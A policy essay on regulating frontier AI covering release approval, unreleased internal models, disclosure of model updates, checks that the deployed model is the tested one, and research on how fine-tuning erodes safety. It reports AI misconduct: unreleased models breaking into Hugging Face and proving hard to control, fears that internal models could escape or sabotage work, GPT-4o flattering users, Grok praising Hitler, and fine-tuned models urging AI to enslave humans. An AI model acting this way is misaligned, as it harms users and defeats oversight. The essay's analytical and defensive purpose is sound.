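The episode is weaker evidence that officials will find the important problems before release. The US and British governments and private testers had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Three days after the launch, the US government acted on a weakness that Amazon's researchers had found. Requiring approval before release would probably catch an obvious danger, but models would still need testing afterward.

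Even Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It wants the same rules for all frontier developers. Its argument may still be right even though a company that has already paid for extensive safeguards has a commercial interest in making its competitors do the same.

### The case against it

Delay is the most obvious cost. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue and a new model would raise that by 10%. Holding the model back for 30 days would cost the developer about $164 million. If customers lost five times as much, the total cost would be close to $1 billion. The wait would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by about one percentage point. A reduction that large might be plausible for a model with a new and dangerous ability, but hardly for a routine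 update.

The delays in 2026 were short. GPT-5.6 waited 12 days between its limited launch and government clearance, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Neither figure includes the time spent preparing for review. Two cases also don't show what would happen if officials had 20 models to examine at once.

Critics on both the left and the right worry, with reason, about political discretion. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or approving a company in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool, even if it was created with good intentions.

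The evidence of actual abuse is ambiguous. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over the government's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June directive arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company had motivated it. But officials restricted OpenAI two weeks later, which suggests that they weren't only punishing Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Without published reasons, though, it is hard to tell an honest decision from a corrupt one.

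Approval could also entrench the largest companies. Officials briefed only a handful of companies on the August framework, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that others would stay out because they knew too little about it. The cost of testing needn't be a great barrier. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards, which would cost about $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford that. Specialist staff would add to the cost, but large companies may gain a bigger advantage from knowing which officials to call than from having more money for testing.

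The last objection is that rules lag behind the technology. The executive order avoids much of this problem by letting officials revise their benchmark. But the benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't judge its quality. The order's test for covered models also concerns only hacking, so a model with a new and dangerous ability in biology could fall outside it.

Officials can also be too strict. Anthropic expects people to eventually find ways around every developer's safeguards, so a rule against releasing models with any known bypass would stop almost all releases. The company proposes instead to score each bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. A regulator could use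 a similar scale to decide when to intervene, but it should do the scoring itself.

### A short wait with a deadline

American merger law offers a useful compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information, but to block the deal they normally have to persuade a court.

An AI law could require developers to submit the few most capable models, with their safeguards, 30 days before release. If the regulator did nothing in that time, the developer could launch. To hold a model longer, the regulator would have to identify a specific danger in writing, and the developer could appeal within days. Congress could let officials keep the dangerous details secret but require them to announce that they had delayed the release and give the general reason. Conner proposes a similar temporary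 power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

Allowing release after 30 days unless the regulator blocks it would give small developers the same deadline as large ones and make it harder for officials to stall a company they dislike. But an understaffed regulator might let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time. Releasing open weights can't be undone, so the law should require the regulator's consent for an open-weight model that exceeds a published danger threshold.

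### Models that stay inside the company

Rules about release don't cover models that a company never releases. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and the article doesn't estimate how many employees share these views, but neither company denied the basic concern in its reply.

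OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security.

The staff are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A strict release rule could encourage this, because a developer that couldn't get approval might keep the model for its own research and sell the results, such as a drug design or a piece of software. In Illinois, this probably wouldn't count as deployment, but the model could still escape or sabotage the company's work. Unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, so a test required only before release could have come too late.

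The Illinois summaries are a start, but a model that employees begin using on January 2 might not appear in one until the end of March. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that hasn't made one has little to send. From 2028, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they assess risks from internal use and how they review those assessments before using a model "extensively". The Act doesn't define that word, so a company could let hundreds of engineers work with a model for weeks before deciding that the use had become extensive.

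A better rule would require developers to assess a frontier model before first giving it internet access or permission to change the company's systems, and to send the regulator a summary within a week. The assessment could be narrower than the one before public release and focus on whether the model can evade monitoring or break out of its test environment. Developers would worry about leaks, but Illinois already exempts these summaries from public records requests and limits access to officials with a specific need to read them.

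## Disclosing fine-tuning and other changes to a released model

Pre-release test results apply to a model only until the developer changes it, which can happen within weeks. In the year after OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024, the company made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing its name. Anyone who relied on the original test results in April 2025 was using results for an older version.

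### How a tested model changes under the same name

The developer of a hosted chatbot can fine-tune the weights, rewrite the system prompt, add tools or adjust the filters without changing the name that users see. Suppose a test showed that the chatbot gives no useful help with making nerve agents. Fine-tuning can change that result even if the developer only wanted a friendlier chatbot, because the same weights affect answers on every subject. A new web-search tool might find a step that the model couldn't provide. A looser filter might let through instructions that the model could already write. Developers also make changes to save money, such as rounding the weights to fewer digits or giving the model less time to reason.

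A developer that updates the weights six times a year, the filters 12 times and the system prompt 26 times makes 44 changes, so each version lasts about eight days on average. If a full round of testing takes a month, the results will usually apply to a version that users no longer have.

Test results about a model's capabilities can stay valid longer than results about its refusals. If testers find that a model can write working malware, a new system prompt may hide that ability but won't remove it. How often the chatbot refuses requests for malware, however, can change quickly. A regulator could let findings about capabilities stand until the weights or tools change, and require a new refusal test after a significant change to the weights, prompt or filters.

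Business customers can often choose a dated version of a model, which the developer promises not to change before its retirement date. People who use the developer's own chatbot usually get whichever version the developer is serving that day.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in unusual detail.

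The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI tested the update in four ways before launch. Automated tests covered subjects such as math, coding and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with questions about suicide and health. Experts talked to the model, and a small group of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions. The automated tests and the A/B test had good results. Some of the experts said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could confirm or dismiss their concern.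 It launched the update because the users in the A/B test liked it.

The A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault. The Stanford study of sycophancy found that people tend to prefer models that flatter them, so a model can win such a comparison because it flatters users.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Its flattery included validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

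OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. A fuller list of test scores would only have reassured people. It would have been more useful to disclose that OpenAI had started rewarding user approval, had no test for flattery and had gone ahead despite some testers' doubts. An outside researcher who knew about the reward and the missing test could have tested for flattery on the first day, which might have brought the withdrawal forward by a day or two. Disclosure might have helped more inside the company, because someone would have had to approve the gap before launch if OpenAI had needed to write "not tested for flattery" in a public notice.

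OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests, let behavior problems block a launch, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on X, the social network. It failed badly twice in 2025 after changes to its instructions.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI didn't mention any test of the new prompt in the statement, and a change that skipped review probably skipped testing too. The company also didn't name the person responsible or give the exact wording of the change. It promised to publish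 Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The July failure was worse. PolitiFact reported that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt telling it to assume media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to another part of the software accidentally reactivated some old instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's home and assaulting him.

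xAI noticed the problem that morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. It then ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines it identified. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging.

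xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told lawmakers that the company conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update, Jewish Insider reported. Lim added that this incident involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. If xAI did evaluate the July 7 update, the tests missed behavior that users saw within a day. Otherwise, its testing didn't cover that part of the software. Lim said xAI had since added more tests before release.

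An automatic public log would probably have helped in May, because it would have shown the new instruction as soon as it took effect. In July xAI was already publishing prompts, but they misled outsiders. Willison (2025) first suspected the lines added over the holiday weekend, then found that the lines xAI blamed weren't in its published prompts. Willison recommended replacing xAI's manual publication process with an automatic one. An automatic process could still miss instructions that other software inserts later, so a log should record the complete instructions that reach the model, without users' messages.

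A more basic limit of prompt logs is that they don't show weaknesses in a model's weights. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change couldn't push other companies' models into such behavior. If he is right, the prompt triggered the problem, but the underlying weakness was in the weights. Testers should therefore try a model with some badly written system prompts as well as the one the developer plans to use.

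Published system prompts let outsiders run useful experiments. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under several of its past system prompts. Asked whether the left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May 16 prompt but answered under the July 6 one. These experiments show how a prompt affects the current model, but they may not exactly reproduce the old chatbot if the weights have changed since.

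Without a public log of a model's changes and safety tests, outsiders have to ask the company about them. For example, lawmakers asked xAI in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) which safety tests it completes before updating Grok and whether it had followed a different process on May 14.

### When the law requires a new report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but it requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. The Illinois General Assembly copied this arrangement.

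Each developer can set its own rule for which changes count, and neither state has to approve it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, sensibly called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, but another developer could count only models with a new name. Smaller frontier developers must also make these reports but don't need a framework, so they never have to explain how they decide. In Illinois, even large frontier developers don't have to publish a framework until 2028, a year after the reporting duty begins. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

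Several small changes can also add up to a large one. If a developer treats a change as substantial only when it raises novices' success rate on a dangerous task by more than 10%, ten updates that each raise it by 5% would together raise it by 63% without requiring a report. The rule should require developers to compare each new version with the last one that was fully tested.

The required contents of a California report do not include a description of what changed, so the report on a modified model could be almost identical to the report on the original. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework.

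The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require that description. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set detailed criteria by regulation, which is much better than leaving the definition to each developer.

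But the bill's definition seems to leave out the most obvious case, which is retraining the weights. A developer that does this and offers the result through the same website with the same features hasn't clearly changed how the model is deployed. A regulator might treat the retrained model as new, but the definition should include changes to the weights.

California's AB 2013, a separate law on training data, has a broader definition that covers any update to a generative AI system that materially changes how it works or performs, including retraining or fine-tuning. The GPT-4o update would probably have qualified, in which case the developer would have had to describe the data it used, but not its test results.

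The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including how they trained and tested the model. The AI Office can request this documentation, and companies that build on the model receive their own version, but the public gets only a summary of the training data. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice agree to update their risk report if a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the model safe enough. If they made the change deliberately, they must update the report before releasing the change.

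| Rule | Change that triggers disclosure | Who defines the trigger | Description of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | "Substantially modified version" of a frontier model | The developer | Not expressly required |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Significant change in deployment that requires a catastrophic-risk assessment | The Under Secretary | Public |
| California AB 2013 | Update that materially changes how a system works or performs | The statute | Training data only |
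| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Change that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | The code, which the developer applies | To the AI Office |

Neither Grok incident would clearly have required a report under the American frontier laws, because xAI changed the instructions around the model without changing its weights. The GPT-4o update changed the weights, but its main danger was emotional harm, which those laws don't cover. The laws also don't require these reports before deployment. After two of its unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

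### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a release under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards at that level to keep the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

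OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous.

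The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI said the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it admitted it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public doesn't know how the state reads the law. SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements may not protect OpenAI, because it applies only to the ban on misleading claims and doesn't expressly excuse a developer that misreads its own framework and breaks it. But OpenAI wrote the framework, so a court may give some weight to what OpenAI says it meant, which could weaken the Midas Project's argument.

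The argument would have been much easier to settle if OpenAI had corrected the framework before the release. A developer can meet the reporting duty with a long safety report, so one sentence in that report can change how people understand a binding promise in the framework. If a developer thinks a safeguard in its framework doesn't apply to a release, it should have to name the safeguard, quote the clause it relies on and give its evidence.

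### What companies disclose now

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored major developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, though some of the fall may reflect new questions and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has. An outsider would need to know about the data and computing power used in a fine-tuning update, among other things.

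Labs also differ in whether they publish system prompts. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts for its user-facing chat systems, with an archive going back to July 2024. xAI had also published Grok prompts in 2025, including two dated corrections that July. One added an instruction not to base answers on Elon Musk's stated beliefs (quoted in Willison, 2025).

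### A disclosure entry

A law could require a short, standard entry for each significant change. The table is an example entry for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, based on what OpenAI later disclosed.

| Field | Entry for the GPT-4o update | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and version | Rolled out April 24–25, 2025; replaces the previous GPT-4o | Public |
| Purpose | Make the default personality more intuitive and effective | Public |
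| Parts changed | Weights, including a new reward signal from user ratings | Public in outline; the regulator sees how much each reward signal counts |
| Type of data | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fresher data | Public by category; the regulator sees sources and amounts |
| Compute | Not disclosed | Public as a range; the regulator sees the exact figure |
| Approved by | Not disclosed | Public by job title; the regulator sees the name and the record of the decision |
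| Tests rerun | Automated tests, safety tests, expert trials, A/B test | Public |
| Relevant tests not run | Sycophancy | Public |
| Results before and after | No figures disclosed | Public, except details that would help an attacker |
| Testers' reservations | Some experts felt the behavior was slightly off | Public in summary; the regulator sees them in full, without names |

Publishing test results from before and after a change is more useful than publishing only the new score. If a model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 94% in a month, readers who see only the 94% may think it is good and miss the drop. The developer should run both versions on the same questions with the same settings and include a margin of error.

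The regulator should normally receive the complete entry. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact. California and Illinois don't require this for transparency reports. Illinois requires large developers to publish their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, and change entries should also use one so that a hospital's software could flag any update that lowered a model's score on medical questions.

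### Checking that the deployed model is the tested one

A disclosure entry is useful only if it describes the version the company is serving. An outsider can check this by comparing outputs or digital fingerprints, or by inspecting the company's logs.

To compare outputs, an evaluator saves the tested model's answers to a set of questions and later puts the same questions to the public product. One different answer proves little because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the tested model refused 950 of 1,000 borderline requests and the public one refuses 930. If the model had not changed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With 3,000 requests each and the same refusal rates, that probability would fall to about 0.1%.

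Comparing the full text of answers can reveal more. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. It detected alterations such as fine-tuning or rounded weights with a median success rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten answers per question. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

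A regulator that ran a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 18 false alarms a year. If it acted only after two independent tests in a row had raised an alarm, it would expect to act on about one false alarm a year. Under this rule, a test that catches 77.4% of changes would catch about 60% in the first two days, and could catch others on later days if they remained in place.

A statistical difference doesn't show that the model became more dangerous, since new chips or rounding can also alter its wording slightly. The test can also miss a change that affects only rare requests. And a company could recognize an evaluator's account and send the evaluator's questions to the old version, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. Evaluators should send some questions from ordinary accounts.

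A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, and the chance that two different files share a hash is small enough to ignore. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can publish the hash of the tested weights, and anyone can compare it with the hash of the file they downloaded.

Outsiders can't check the hash of a hosted model because they never see the file. They have to trust the company's statement about which model is running, unless secure hardware confirms it. Some AI chips can sign a record of the software they loaded, which lets an outsider verify it without seeing the weights. This is much harder for a service that runs on many thousands of chips.

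The hash also has to cover the system prompt, filters and tool settings, because a hash without them would not have changed in either Grok incident. A company that wants to keep a prompt secret can add a long random string to the text, publish the hash of the result, and keep the prompt and string private. In a later dispute, it can show both to the regulator, who recalculates the hash to check whether anyone has altered the text.

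Logs record which version the company served and when. An auditor could pick random moments and compare the log with the disclosure entries. If an undisclosed version had run 5% of the time, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding it. But the same number of checks would have about a 65% chance of missing a version that ran for 16 hours in a 90-day quarter, as the faulty Grok instructions did. Software should therefore compare every change in the log with the entries. If each record includes the hash of the one before it and the regulator keeps regular copies of the latest hash, the company can't rewrite old records without being detected.

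These checks work best together because hashes and logs can show exactly when something changed, and comparing outputs gives some evidence that the company's records match what customers receive.

### Secrets, attackers and frequent updates

The strongest objection to disclosure is that it could expose trade secrets. xAI made this argument when it sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, a training data disclosure law. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, takes property and is too vague, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

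In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The decision doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional, and xAI appealed. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports the state's argument that the law requires only factual information to help consumers choose between products. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected an appeal ruling later in 2026.

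xAI's objection is hard to square with how little AB 2013 requires. Developers can describe their data in general terms and give its size as a range, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their disclosures, according to LawAI. The objection would be much stronger against publishing the exact mixture of reward signals in a fine-tuning run, which could save a competitor months of experiments. The entry above therefore gives those details only to the regulator. If the courts did strike down public disclosure of this kind, confidential reports to a regulator might still survive.

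Some details, such as filter rules, should stay secret for security, since a published list of blocked phrases would show attackers what to rephrase. Ordinary system prompts are less sensitive. Determined users can often extract them anyway, and Anthropic has published its own for more than two years, evidently finding the risk acceptable.

The burden of disclosure depends on how many changes need a full entry. Of the 44 yearly changes in the earlier example, the 38 changes to prompts and filters could mostly go into an automatic log, with filter details visible only to the regulator. Each of the six weight updates would need an entry and a fixed set of tests. Testing the model on 10,000 questions, at 2,000 tokens each, would cost about $200 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Having 20 experts spend a day with the model might add $16,000 at $100 an hour. Six such updates would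 cost under $100,000 a year, a trivial amount for a company with $500 million in revenue.

Time may matter more than money, because if every change had to wait for paperwork, companies would put off safety fixes as well as risky updates. OpenAI rightly changed its system prompt on a Sunday night without waiting to write a report. A rule should let a developer make an urgent fix at once and file the entry within, say, three days. It should also let the developer return to a version that has already passed the required tests without repeating them first. Companies would be tempted to call every change urgent, so the entry should explain the emergency, and the developer should still have to run the usual tests within two weeks.

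## What later modification does to a tested model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, other companies can change the model, for example by training it on their own customer emails. Experiments since 2023 show that the developer's test results often no longer apply after such training, especially results about what the model refuses to do.

### The 2023 finding

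The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 prohibited kinds of use, and tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on them before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so the prompt couldn't explain any difference.

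Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to almost 90%. More surprisingly, harmless data also raised the rate. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 105 of the 330 requests (31.8%), up from 18 (5.5%). Llama went from 1 to 53. Adding 250 examples of proper refusals to the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, still far above the original 5.5%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

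Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful works against training it to refuse. Training on examples in which the assistant always does what the user asks could plausibly have either effect.

A Stanford HAI policy brief concluded in January 2024 that a closed model which customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open one than policy debates had assumed. The brief is right about refusals, but a company that hosts the fine-tuned model can still screen the training data and close a customer's account.

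### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. A Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), summarizes their study, which appeared in Nature in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, suggesting for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0% of them. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

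Fine-tuning on bad data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reproduced the insecure code result and then trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions per field. The degree of misalignment was similar in every field. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, so a company that only skims its training data may miss the more harmful errors.

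Later work gives firmer rates for smaller models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one each fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, with 168 questions from outside those subjects. Each model answered every question eight times, for 1,344 answers per model, and the misaligned share was 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively. A model's eight answers to the same question aren't independent, so the gap between the finance model and the other two could be partly chance, but chance can't explain rates this high. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared the open model OLMo 3 7B before and after training on wrong advice. Over 95% of its answers were aligned before the training, and over 40% were misaligned afterward. The rate varied widely among the 44 test questions and was generally highest on those about safety and harm,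 so a test of only ten questions could miss much of the problem, depending on which ten were chosen.

These experiments used training data that was wrong throughout, and few businesses have data that bad. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models, built from two base models, whose training data was half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment (18%, plus or minus 8 points). Emergent misalignment is therefore probably a small risk for a company whose records contain occasional mistakes. The more common danger is the loss of refusals that the 2023 study found.

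### Fine-tuned models in real use

By 2026, researchers were testing published or deployed models as well as ones they had trained for experiments. The results varied much more than in 2023.

Medical fine-tuning has produced some of the largest changes in safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several medical models on 1,100 dangerous medical requests, using GPT-5 to judge the answers. Llama gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the requests. One medical fine-tune of Llama, UltraMedical, did so for 61.2%, and another for 4.8%. Knowing that a company has fine-tuned Llama on medical data therefore reveals very little about how safe the result is.

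The choice of test also matters. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of 100 models that included widely deployed medical and legal ones, found that models often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to models controlling a simulated hospital robot. They compared 14 medical models with the general models these came from and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training.

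*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited public fine-tunes of small models from Hugging Face. The table shows, in percentage points, how seven of these differed from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A plus sign means the fine-tuned model did better.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful requests | Help with hacking | Needless refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
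| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |

Six of the seven models handled harmful requests worse than the original, but mostly by a few points. Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points, counting the raw model from before Meta's safety training. Without it the average is 3.1, and a single model accounts for most of that. They chose models with good documentation, so the sample may not represent the rest of the site. The Abliterated model's result is puzzling because its name refers to a method of removing refusals, yet it lost less than the coding model did. Either the removal worked badly or the test isn't very sensitive.

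In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh studied small models fine-tuned as customer-support assistants, which is closer to ordinary business use. They found that training data containing personal information made the models less safe and more likely to leak private details.

Some of the measured harm may come from errors by the automated judge. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Models trained on multiple-choice exams began to answer everything with a single letter. The judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, although an answer such as "B" contains no harmful information. For the two larger models, the measured harm rose early in training and returned to about its original level by the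 end, when accuracy on the task was generally highest.

### Why the size of the change is a poor guide

It would be convenient if a regulator could ignore small modifications. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^6) = 1.44 × 10^17 operations

If the original training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, the company has added one five-millionth of that amount. EU guidelines treat a modifier as a provider when the added computing power reaches a third of the original, which is over a million times what the company used. Yet 6,000 examples were enough to cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and far fewer removed most refusals in the 2023 study.

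Measuring how far the weights moved wouldn't work either. In one experiment in *Lost in Refusal* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised the measured rate of harmful answers in Korean by 14.1 points. The researchers also made two random changes to the original weights, each as large as the fine-tuning change in every part of the model, and detected no rise. Applying only a quarter of the fine-tuning change still raised the rate by 4.0 points, while the model's score on its task didn't detectably fall. These were exploratory tests with few runs, but they suggest that the direction of a change matters more than its size.

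The content of the training data alone isn't a reliable guide to how fine-tuning will affect a model's safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated the same 1,000 harmless examples into eight other languages and trained six small models on each version. Including repeats and different settings, they tested 357 models. Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT hardly changed after training in English. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Other combinations of model and language led to more refusals. A Brazilian company that tested its model only in English could have missed the increase in harmful compliance.

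Even repeating the same training can give a different result. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained detectors of invented answers using 36 setups, running each setup 59 times and changing only the random choices. In one setup, about a fifth of the runs fell below the required accuracy, and some were close to guessing. The failures were in performance, not in refusals, but they matter for a service that repeats one setup for hundreds of customers, because one customer's good test result doesn't show that the next customer's model works.

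### Attacking a model before releasing it

A developer can't test every version that others might make of an open-weight model, but it can try to make the most dangerous one itself. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was less capable than OpenAI's o3, which was below the "high" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework, but it may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

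This is probably the most useful test a law could require for open weights, because one result covers many later modifications. If a skilled team with plenty of computing power can't push the model past a danger threshold, a hospital that fine-tunes it to summarize patient notes is very unlikely to do so by accident. If the team succeeds, the developer can no longer count the model's refusals as a reason to release it.

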